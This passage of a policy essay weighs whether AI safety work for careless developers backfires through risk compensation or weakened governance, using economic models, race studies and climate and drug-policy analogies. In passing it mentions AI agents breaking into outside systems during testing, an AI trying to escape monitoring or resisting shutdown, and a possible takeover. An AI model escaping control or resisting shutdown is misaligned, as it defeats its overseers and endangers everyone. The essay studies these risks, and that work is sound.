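*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*),

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Survival is certain if *C* is zero. It becomes less likely as *C* rises, but more slowly when *S* is large.

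If humanity survives, the developer gains *C* + *k*. Here *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than catastrophe, which counts as zero. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit to the gain. The developer's expected gain is therefore

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit added, and lowers the first by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer should keep going until the two are equal, which happens at

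*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the danger from even the first bit of capability outweighs its benefit, so the developer chooses zero capability. Otherwise the chance of survival is exp(−1 + *k*/*S*), so the effect of safety work on survival depends on *k*.

| Safety work *S* | Survival if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
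| 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

With *k* = 0, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe. Doubling the safety work halves the danger of each unit of capability, and the developer responds by doubling capability. This fully offsets the safety work, so the chance of survival stays at 1/e, or about 0.37, however much safety work people do.

With *k* = 1, the developer prefers life without AI to catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical case. At *S* = 1 it builds nothing dangerous and everybody survives. At *S* = 2 it chooses *C* = 1, and at *S* = 4 it chooses *C* = 3. Raising *S* from 2 to 4 halves the danger per unit of capability, but the developer triples capability in response, so the extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

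Safety work helps throughout only if *k* is negative, which means the developer thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe. With *k* = −1, the developer takes enormous risks from the start, choosing *C* = 3 when *S* is only 2. Doubling *S* raises *C* by just two-thirds, to 5, so survival improves.

Trammell explains these results by treating safety work as a cut in the price of capability. If a government subsidizes carrots, people buy more carrots, but they may buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes. In this comparison, capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes. The full offset also occurs with other formulas for survival. With *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, for example, survival stays at two-thirds whatever *S* is.

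### When more capability stops being useful

The model so far assumes that the developer can always gain more by increasing capability. In practice, technology and cost limit the developer's gains at any given time. Suppose that *k* = 1 and that capability beyond *C* = 3 is useless. The last column of this table shows the expected gain of a person who benefits from AI as much as the developer does but loses far more in a catastrophe (*k* = 10).

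| *S* | *C* | Survival | Developer's expected gain | Expected gain if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 | 3.32 | 10.8 |

Once *S* passes 4, the developer has no reason to go further, and any additional safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Early safety improvements therefore led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later ones greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly. NASCAR drivers, by contrast, are still far from the point where more speed stops being useful.

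The developer's expected gain rises with each row of the table. The developer could always respond to better safety research by leaving *C* unchanged and accepting the lower risk, so it raises *C* only when that benefits it more. The person with a *k* of 10 bears the same risk but has no say in the choice, and is worse off than at *S* = 1 until *S* reaches about 11.4. Anyone who cares about future generations more than the developer does is in a similar position.

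### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the same problem without equations. If an AI system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it. If it is very well aligned, releasing it is fairly safe. A "dangerous valley" lies in between, where release is worth the risk for the developer but not for society. Alignment work that takes a system into the valley and no further makes everyone else less safe. The same can happen before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous during training.

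In the table, the valley for a person with a *k* of 10 lies between *S* = 1 and *S* = 11.4. Research that moves *S* from 1 to 4 does harm if everybody then stops, but it is also a necessary step toward *S* = 16. A researcher who thinks the field is in the valley could therefore conclude that the field should move faster, since stopping makes sense only if research can't get *S* past the valley.

Guest and colleagues suggest remedies that change the developer's decision, such as a licensing system. A regulator with a *k* of 10 would allow no dangerous AI until *S* exceeded 10, so at *S* = 8 survival would be certain instead of 69 percent likely. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers share out profits above a very high level. If the clause took half of every gain from capability, the developer would choose *C* = *S* − 2*k*. With *S* = 4 and *k* = 1, that lowers *C* from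 3 to 2 and raises survival from 0.47 to 0.61. Both remedies are forms of prevention, and neither requires anyone to do less safety work.

### Misjudged risk and developers who won't slow down

In Trammell's model, the developer knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. If it instead always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the probability of survival is then 0.22 instead of 0.61, and the developer's true expected gain is 0.89, less than the 1 it would get by building nothing. So safety work is guaranteed to benefit developers only if they judge the risk correctly.

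A constant exaggeration like this makes the world more dangerous but doesn't change whether extra safety work helps or hurts. Exaggerating each improvement can make the extra work harmful. If *k* = 0 and the developer thinks that doubling *S* has made its AI four times as safe, the chance of survival drops from 0.37 at *S* = 1 to 0.14 at *S* = 2. The painted crosswalks did harm in the same way. Trammell therefore recommends safety work whose benefits developers underestimate, and testing that shows them how dangerous their AI is. One commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers want different things, and thought they mostly disagree about the facts. If so, better evidence about the danger could help more than the model suggests.

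The more important objection is that developers may not be holding back now. Another commenter argued that AI companies are going more or less as fast as they can and may continue to until the end. In the model, they would already be at the limit, where risk compensation is impossible and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but he expected this to change if companies became able to build AI with enormous benefits and large risks, because they would then have a reason to hold back until safety research caught up.

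Safety work is therefore most likely to backfire with a cautious developer, who has caution to give up. It is least likely to backfire at the careless companies in poorly governed scenarios, for which Shlegeris designed his cheap measures, so this form of risk compensation should worry people least there.

The kind of safety work matters too. Trammell would rather make it much safer to deploy a moderately capable system that the company was going to release anyway than make it safer to deploy an extremely capable one that fear was keeping off the market. The model also doesn't include the time a developer needs to raise capability after a safety paper appears, and risk is lower during that time. Trammell deliberately left out the possibility that a company does less safety work of its own when outsiders do more, which would further reduce the benefit of the outside work.

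### Races between developers

Trammell's developer has no rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled two states racing to use a risky technology, such as a new AI weapon, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Each state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. Making the most powerful version slightly safer can tempt both states to use it, and one state's decision puts pressure on the other. So as safety improves, the total risk of disaster can rise before it falls, as in Trammell's capped model. Between bitter enemies, safety research starts to reduce the total risk sooner, because they would have used the most powerful version anyway.

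*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents another model, this one of competing companies. A breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, but each company then accepts a more dangerous system to beat the others, and the benefit can vanish. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that this doesn't happen when higher performance is already prohibitively expensive. It adds that a breakthrough could raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and calls this highly unlikely in practice. Backfire looks almost normal in Trammell's *k* = 1 case, by contrast, but Trammell thinks risk compensation is usually only partial.

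Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a race between three AI companies using illustrative numbers. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that finishes sooner has a better chance of leading the market, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. In the baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share spent on capabilities to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements in safety research, speeding up cancels up to 34 percent of the risk reduction they would otherwise get. The offset is partial in these cases, with Evans's *f*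 between about −0.26 and −0.34.

Gan's model also shows why withholding safety research might not make companies careful. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, companies race as fast as they can and the risk reaches 89 percent. A company slows down partly to give safety research time to work, so it has less reason to wait if the research achieves little.

Prevention reduces the risk far more in this model. A common rule on how much computing power companies can use for capability, set to maximize their joint value, cuts the risk from 75 to 6 percent and lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. Gan contrasts this with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If the accord led every company to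 raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall to about 54 percent, even though the companies would also race faster.

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast, so the direction of the results is more informative than the percentages. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed several other inputs. In the model, the companies also know the risk and care only about the final prize and their own survival.

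Safety progress can even encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that risk disaster only when the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. If being ahead of the research becomes less dangerous, the firms are more likely to race, which is ordinary risk compensation. If the research advances faster, they are more likely to hold back, because a firm gives up less growth by waiting. Racing remains possible however fast the research advances, but the result undermines the assumption that anything that helps safety must also weaken caution.

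### A fixed budget or a fixed level of risk

Shlegeris uses a more hopeful model in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer has a "safety budget", which is how much usefulness it will give up to make its AI safer. People who want more safety can try to increase the budget, or invent techniques that make AI safer for the same loss of usefulness.

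Whether risk compensation occurs depends on what the developer holds constant. Suppose a company will accept AI that is 5 percent less useful for the sake of safety. A better technique then makes the AI safer for the same 5 percent loss, and nothing offsets the gain. If the company instead aims to keep the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, the same technique lets it spend less on safety or build something more capable, and the risk stays at 1 percent. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario have a small, fixed share of the company's computing power, so their work is closer to the first case.

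The budget model also covers a developer that shares the researcher's values and beliefs but has to hurry to stay ahead of a reckless rival. If AI becomes safer, this developer may well take more risk elsewhere, for example by moving even faster. This isn't a loss, because the researcher would have made the same choice. Risk compensation is a problem only to the extent that the developer and the researcher disagree.

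Shlegeris warns that the model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. The company will then choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. He still thinks a few insiders with cheap techniques could reduce the risk substantially, but he now puts less weight on that plan and more on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. This is a shift toward prevention by someone who has done a lot to promote protective work. He also worries that focusing on what people with little influence can do has biased his thinking.

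### The doomed climber

A different argument against safety measures doesn't require the developer to respond at all. In Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety*, three philosophers imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

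- A serious safety failure will certainly happen, for example one that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure is certain and would kill a million people. If the measure gives an even chance that no such failure ever happens, a later failure would have to kill more than two million people before the measure increased expected deaths. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety can't improve fast enough, because it depends on fallible people and equipment and requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. They add that even if safety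 and danger stayed roughly balanced, danger would eventually exceed safety by chance. These are good reasons to expect some failures over a long enough period, but they don't show that safety work leaves the chance of the worst ones unchanged.

Another reply is that we should count all the failures, not only the first. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village means the first successful attack is larger, but it still saves 2,000 people. The philosophers accept this when the attacks are independent. They respond that AI which seems safe could attract more money and bring the final catastrophe forward, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. Guest and colleagues, for example, think it may have been good that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot without using available techniques to make it less obviously misaligned, since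 its behavior made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm.

Others propose to limit the damage when AI fails, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug, but doubt that such measures could contain a vastly more powerful AI. They also consider handles bolted to the rock, which help the climber get higher but give her something to grab when she slips, and concede that these could be a great idea.

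Much of the work for poorly governed scenarios resembles the handles more than the chalk. Monitoring may let a company use a more powerful AI, but it might also stop that AI when it tries to escape. Training that makes an AI behave well only until it becomes more powerful is chalk, and the argument is a fair reason not to rely on it. Delaying a failure may also reduce its harm if safety research and regulation improve faster during the delay than AI becomes dangerous.

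### What developers actually do

In 2024 Trammell knew of no estimates of risk compensation for AI. As a possible example, he suggested that training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more reliable, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable systems than they otherwise would have. That is plausible, but the same training also made AI more useful and easier to sell, so companies might have released the more capable systems even if they had never worried about safety.

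*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how rivals affect people playing a simplified AI race. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. This supports the assumption in the race models that competition leads to risk-taking. The experiment didn't test whether people take more risks when the technology becomes safer, and the players weren't running AI companies.

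Anthropic's promise to pause resembled Trammell's formula, because better protections would have allowed more capable AI. The company later abandoned the promise, which suggests that safety was limiting its speed less than the promise implied. But Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and that other leading executives soon supported the idea. If companies do slow down, they will have more caution to give up as safety improves, and risk compensation will become a more serious concern than it is now.

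Drug policy offers a rough test of the model outside AI. Trammell uses heroin as an example of something people would do far more if it weren't dangerous, and says it would not be surprising if making it slightly safer caused more deaths. Naloxone makes heroin safer, but the studies mostly point to fewer deaths. The test is imperfect because drug users have reasons not to count on naloxone, but it suggests that people adjust their behavior less precisely than Trammell's developer does. An AI company has analysts, release schedules and investors, so it may adjust more than drug users do. Its internal records could show whether it released a more capable system earlier because a new safeguard had passed its tests.

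## What separates the cases, and where AI falls

An AI company that took more risks because its safeguards had improved would be like a drug user who injects more because naloxone is nearby. Rival companies could also respond to those safeguards, as Soviet leaders could have responded to American shelters. AI safety work for poorly governed scenarios therefore raises both problems, which mostly arose separately in the older disputes.

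| | Climate adaptation | Solar geoengineering | Syringes and naloxone | Civil defense | AI safety for poorly governed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people protected choose the risk? | Mostly not | Partly, since it protects the biggest emitters too | Yes | Leaders do, most citizens don't | Developers do, almost everybody else doesn't |
| How did critics expect it to backfire, and did it? | Political substitution: not in experiments. Use as cover: yes | Political substitution: mainly when oversold | Risk compensation: disputed for syringes, mostly not found for naloxone. Normalization: barely tested | Adversary response, bolder leaders, normalization: no decisive test | Normalization, political substitution, risk compensation: little direct evidence. Use as cover: alleged against companies |
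| Can a rival react? | Hardly | Yes, by cutting emissions less or adding more cooling | No | Yes, by striking first or building bigger weapons | Yes, by developing AI faster |
| Is the harm measured and repeated? | Floods are, effects on emissions policy are hard to trace | Not for full deployment | Yes | Not for nuclear war | Small failures are, a takeover would not be |
| Do those who profit from the hazard fund or cite it? | Opponents of emissions cuts cite it | Critics expect polluters to cite it, and a startup sells credits | No sign that dealers do | Governments with nuclear weapons funded it | Developers fund and cite much AI safety work |
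| What did refusal cost, and whom? | Late flood defenses, mainly in poor countries | Delayed research, with no clear victims yet | Infections and probably deaths among drug users | No known war deaths, but many people were left exposed | Unknown, possibly everyone |

Risk compensation should have been most likely in drug policy, because drug users decide for themselves how often to inject. Yet most studies of naloxone found no increase in drug use, and fentanyl may explain Packham's result for syringe exchanges. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because the AI executives who decide how much risk to take would also benefit from the safeguards.

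But overdoses happen every day, whereas an AI takeover would happen at most once. If Indiana closed a syringe exchange and infections rose, it could reopen the exchange within months. A decision not to develop cheap safeguards for careless companies could seem harmless for years and then prove disastrous, and so could a decision to develop them, if they helped to prevent a treaty. The lack of repeated harm doesn't favor either side, but both should be less confident than people arguing about naloxone.

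Smaller AI failures do recur. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed that month that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. If companies reported such incidents consistently, researchers could check whether a new safeguard led the companies to give their agents more freedom. But the companies decide much of what the public learns about these failures, whereas coroners count overdose deaths.

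The comparison with civil defense is also imperfect. Soviet leaders might have feared that shelters would let the United States strike first, but a safeguard that stops an AI from escaping gives a competing company no reason to fear an attack. The competitor might still speed up if it thought the safeguard would let its rival move faster. The danger is greater between hostile countries, because reliable control over an AI weapon also makes it more usable.

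### Using exposed people as leverage

People can oppose a sea wall because they expect it to fail, or because the money would save more lives elsewhere. The moral hazard objection is more troubling because it relies on leaving people exposed to keep up the pressure for prevention. A family in Bangladesh goes without an embankment so that voters in richer countries keep worrying about emissions, or a drug user goes without clean syringes so that teenagers learn to fear heroin. Critics who withhold protection to influence somebody else's decision are using the exposed people as leverage, though few would describe their position this way.

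Nuclear deterrence raises a similar problem. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It must really intend to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. Yet if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill many millions of innocent civilians.

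Withholding protection is harder to defend than this threat for two reasons. First, nobody dies if deterrence works, but an undefended coast still floods even if the danger leads voters to cut emissions. Second, a government can decide at the last moment not to retaliate, but it can't build an embankment once the storm has arrived.

An AI takeover would endanger everyone, including company executives and any researchers who refused to work on safeguards. Withholding protection against AI is therefore less unfair than withholding protection against climate change from Bangladesh, but sharing a danger with other people doesn't mean they consented to it. A passenger who throws the lifeboats overboard to make the captain steer more carefully shares the danger, but the other passengers never agreed to it. Most people have no say in how companies develop AI, and future generations have none at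 all.

A more important effect of universal exposure is that the people who would lose the safeguards would also gain from better governance. The family in Bangladesh, by contrast, would give up an embankment now for, at best, slightly less warming decades later. Someone threatened by an AI takeover could reasonably accept weaker safeguards if this made a takeover less likely overall. So when a catastrophe threatens everyone, the objection to using people as leverage depends heavily on whether withholding protection would reduce the total risk.

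This reasoning doesn't cover the ordinary harms of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of these fall on third parties, such as people whose likenesses others use in intimate images without their consent. Leaving these people unprotected to keep legislators alarmed would exploit them just as withholding syringes exploits drug users.

Exposure to a danger also may not make decision-makers careful. In Gan's model, three companies race despite the danger to themselves. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. But most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. If finishing first brought no advantage, more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common limit would disappear. The contest accounts for a smaller share if the companies first start counting all the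 danger they create. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race, so the model shows how companies could ignore a danger to themselves, but not that real ones do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides more direct evidence. Players often chose the unsafe option even when their private risk could reach 90 percent. They were risking far less than their lives, but the result makes it harder to assume that executives will slow down because they're in danger too.

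Disasters also don't reliably produce better policy. A climate professional argues in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem. According to the essay, rapid change requires, besides a disaster, a movement to keep up the pressure and ideas ready to replace the old system. If that's right, leaving people exposed can lead to deaths without improving prevention much.

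### How much good governance the work could cost

We can compare the benefit of safety work with the damage it might do to prevention. Let *q* be the chance of good governance, which might mean an agreement between the United States and China like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Let *g* be the risk of catastrophe under good governance and *b* the risk under poor governance. The total risk is

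*qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose safety work cuts *b* by a fraction *r*, but lowers the chance of good governance by *d*. The total risk becomes

(*q* − *d*)*g* + (1 − *q* + *d*)(1 − *r*)*b*.

The work does net harm if this is higher than the original total, which happens when

*d* > *r*(1 − *q*)*b* / ((1 − *r*)*b* − *g*).

This rule assumes that (1 − *r*)*b* is greater than *g*, meaning that poor governance is still more dangerous than good governance after the safety work. Otherwise, losing good governance would not increase the risk.

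Suppose the risk is 30 percent under poor governance and 5 percent under good governance. If good governance has a 20 percent chance and the work cuts *b* by a fifth, the threshold is 0.25, which is more than *q* itself. Even if the work eliminated any chance of good governance, the total risk would fall slightly, from 25 to 24 percent. If good governance has a 60 percent chance and the work cuts *b* by a tenth, the threshold is about 0.055. The work then does net harm if it lowers the chance of good governance below about 54.5 percent.

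The next table gives the thresholds for other cases, using the same illustrative values of *b* and *g*.

| Chance of good governance | Loss that cancels a 10 percent cut in *b* | Loss that cancels a 20 percent cut in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 points | 25 points (impossible) |
| 40% | 8 points | 19 points |
| 60% | 5.5 points | 13 points |
| 80% | 3 points | 6 points |

So people who are optimistic about governance have more reason to worry about moral hazard than people who have given up on it. If good governance is likely, we probably won't need the safeguards, and weakening support for regulation would lose more. In general, the work can't do net harm if *r* is greater than *q*(1 − *g*/*b*). With a 20 percent chance of good governance and these risks, any work that cuts *b* by more than about 17 percent meets this condition.

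A whole research field might cut *b* by a tenth, but a single project will do far less. If a project cuts *b* by 1 percent, it does net harm if it lowers the chance of good governance by more than about half a percentage point when *q* is 0.6, or one point when *q* is 0.2. So a small project could do net harm without ruining a treaty, but a technical paper that few legislators have heard of is unlikely to change their votes enough to lower the chance of good governance even that much.

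The value of *r* has to include the companies' own response. Suppose the work cuts the danger at a given speed by a fifth, but companies respond by moving faster, which cancels a third of the benefit. Then *r* falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. In the case with a 20 percent chance of good governance, the threshold falls from 25 points to 15. The work could now do net harm, but only if it reduced that chance to below 5 percent.

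Other safety work also helps under good governance, which raises the threshold. If the work cuts both *b* and *g* by a tenth and *q* is 0.6, the threshold rises from 5.5 to 6.7 points.

Gan's figures give a larger threshold because the race in the model is much more dangerous. If companies devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the risk from the race falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common limit on speed, the risk is 4 percent. If that limit had a 60 percent chance of adoption, the extra safety work would do net harm only if it lowered the chance of adoption by more than about 17 percentage points.

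Nobody knows the true value of *q*, and political will could change quickly in either direction. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. But in the same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

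The value of *d* is just as uncertain, but researchers could estimate part of it with experiments like those on geoengineering. They could tell some voters or legislative aides, but not others, about safeguards for careless companies, then ask both groups about a law to license powerful AI. These experiments wouldn't show how company lobbyists would use the same research.

Governments and researchers can also change *d*. In *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) argue that whether to adopt a climate measure that creates moral hazard depends on the size of the effect and on the policies that accompany it. An insurer can mostly change only the price and terms of its coverage, but a government that builds a sea wall can also tax emissions. For AI, the equivalent would be to develop cheap safeguards while supporting a law that limits how fast companies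 can proceed.

Jebari and colleagues also suggest that talking about moral hazard could make it worse, because it presents protection and prevention as substitutes. In Corner and Pidgeon's British experiment, a warning about moral hazard made participants more likely to expect other people to lose motivation, which slightly supports this suggestion.

The effect on governance could even be positive, which would make *d* negative. In *The Hazard of Environmental Morality* (2018), Wagner and Merk write that the real question is how to encourage this "crowding-in effect". In Bloomberg's *Flood Proofing* (2026), Wagner suggests using the need to adapt to motivate deeper emissions cuts. AI researchers could similarly motivate governance by publishing what their monitoring catches.

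### Learning from the adaptation taboo

*Notes from the other existential risk* compares the climate movement's old attitude to adaptation with current attitudes in AI safety. Its author calls the supposed choice between adapting and preventing "clearly a mistake". They wonder whether people working on AI have a "similar flinch", and whether technical alignment and governance overshadow other responses.

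This supports preparing for bad outcomes, but it doesn't quite fit the dispute over work for careless companies. The essay classes technical alignment as prevention, in contrast to measures that help society absorb shocks. Shlegeris's ten employees would do technical work inside the company, so the essay is a better argument for strengthening hospitals and computer networks than for monitoring a careless company's AI.

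One difference the essay lists is that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps a dozen or two countries that matter. The essay suggests this might make AI easier to control. If so, *q* is higher and there is more prevention to lose. A small group of executives can also respond directly to a new safeguard, which a family behind a sea wall can't do. This difference makes the moral hazard objection somewhat stronger for AI than for climate adaptation.

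AI also promises large benefits, including new medicines, which makes restraint harder to defend. The essay contrasts AI with fossil fuels, which nobody claimed would cure cancer. This is a little unfair to fossil fuels, which heated homes and powered hospitals, but clean energy can now provide many of the same benefits. It is harder to find a substitute for a much more capable AI. If only the fear of an accident keeps a company from those benefits, a better safeguard could lead it to release the system, as in Trammell's model.

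Finally, AI moves faster. Climate campaigners had fifteen years to reconsider their taboo, and sea walls built late still protect people from later storms. After a comparable delay in AI, safeguards might no longer be useful. Speed therefore makes refusing to prepare more dangerous, but it also makes preparation harder. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. If he's right, people who want to protect society have their own reason to support prevention.

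The essay leaves out two differences that matter at least as much. A family that builds a flood defense gives a rival no reason to pollute more, but AI safeguards might affect the race to build AI. Warming does its damage over decades, so governments have many chances to correct a mistake, while an AI takeover could be permanent.

Climate campaigners haven't all drawn the same lesson either. In *Has climate policy-making gone completely off the rails?* (April 2026), Spratt objected to advice that Europe should prepare for 3°C of warming. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) described adaptation as a tool to "manage and postpone politically uncomfortable realities". In *Why cutting emissions still matters more than ever*, the ethicist Wouter Peeters repeats the moral hazard warning for adaptation, carbon removal and geoengineering. These writers have a point about politicians who present adaptation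 as a substitute for cutting emissions, but they don't overturn the experiments, which found no sign that the public responds this way.

*What AI governance can learn from climate* makes a second comparison. A reader who works on climate thought many of its parallels were true but had few practical implications, and asked what the AI community could do with them. The author replied with three proposals, all about prevention: make tests of dangerous capabilities legally binding, make countries worse off if they leave an AI treaty, and work through existing political networks. So the history of climate policy doesn't by itself favor protective work, and the case for that work has to rest on how people respond to it.

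### Societal adaptation to AI

GovAI researchers and colleagues made a fuller case for adapting to AI two years before the essay, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish changes to AI itself from changes to the society that uses it. A company can train its AI to refuse dangerous requests or limit who has access. Societal adaptation instead reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it.

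They divide this adaptation into avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which helps avoid the attack. It can train staff to recognize such emails and restrict access to sensitive files, which defends against it. It can also leave false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in learns less.

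Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for doing this as well as changing AI. The first is that controlling AI gets harder as more people can build it. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later one company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. The second reason is that safeguards can fail, because some developers leave them out and users can remove or evade others. The third is that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, an AI that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students.

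The first reason can be true even though, as the essay points out, AI has only a handful of leading developers. Those few companies build the most capable AI, and many more catch up with what they built earlier. Governments might be able to slow the leaders, but they will have much more trouble stopping older capabilities from spreading, so adaptation is most necessary for those.

The definition of societal adaptation excludes moral hazard because it treats as fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. Yet Bernardi and colleagues list safer open release of AI among the benefits of adaptation. If hospitals and power companies had better defenses, a developer could publish a more capable model with less risk. This is risk compensation, but not necessarily a mistake, since open models can help researchers and reduce the power of a few companies. It becomes a problem if developers overestimate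 the defenses, or if they get most of the benefit while others bear the remaining harm.

Adaptation also depends on learning. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a threat, chooses a response, measures whether it worked and starts again. They warn that harms from AI can be harder to trace than those from smoking or climate change, because AI's role is often indirect. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and it may have less time to act on AI.

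The process suits online fraud better than an AI takeover. A bank that loses money to a new scam can change its procedures before the next one. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to a gradual loss of control to AI by removing harmful systems from important positions, much as antitrust agencies break up companies. That could work while people can still switch the systems off. It would come too late against an AI that can resist, so a government would need other protection or would have to prevent anyone from developing such a system.

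### Protection inside the companies that create the danger

Much AI safety work takes place inside the companies that build the most dangerous systems. None of the older cases is a close match. Oil companies don't build most sea walls, and heroin dealers don't run syringe exchanges. Civil defense is the nearest parallel, because the American government controlled both the shelters and the missiles. But the shelters didn't make the missiles more useful, and a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Carmakers also put safety devices in their own products, though in the case Peltzman studied, the government required them.

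An AI company that employs its own safety staff can more easily use their work as cover, since it can cite them and decide what they publish. Risk compensation is also easier, because the same managers can approve a safeguard and a faster release. A city that finishes a sea wall has no comparable control over the world's emissions.

Events in September 2026 show why critics worry about political cover. After a run of AI safety failures, leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised its "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start". An official who opposes regulation could easily cite the accord as a reason not to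 legislate.

But the accord probably didn't cause the deadlock in Congress. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early on the day of the signing that the talks had already stalled. Senators may have known that an agreement was coming, though, and the accord could still make them slower to resume the talks. The accord also promises controls and audits by large companies, which differs greatly from Shlegeris's plan for ten employees with almost no influence.

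Refusing to do safety work also does more harm in AI because of where the work is done. An oil company can't easily stop a city from building a sea wall, but an AI company can keep outsiders away from the systems it uses internally. If its safety staff leave, people elsewhere may be unable to replace them, even with ample funding. Outside auditors with a legal right of access would reduce the dependence on those staff and make it harder for the company to overstate how good its safeguards are. Without such auditors, anyone who urges safety staff to leave a careless company needs to explain who else would notice its AI trying to escape.
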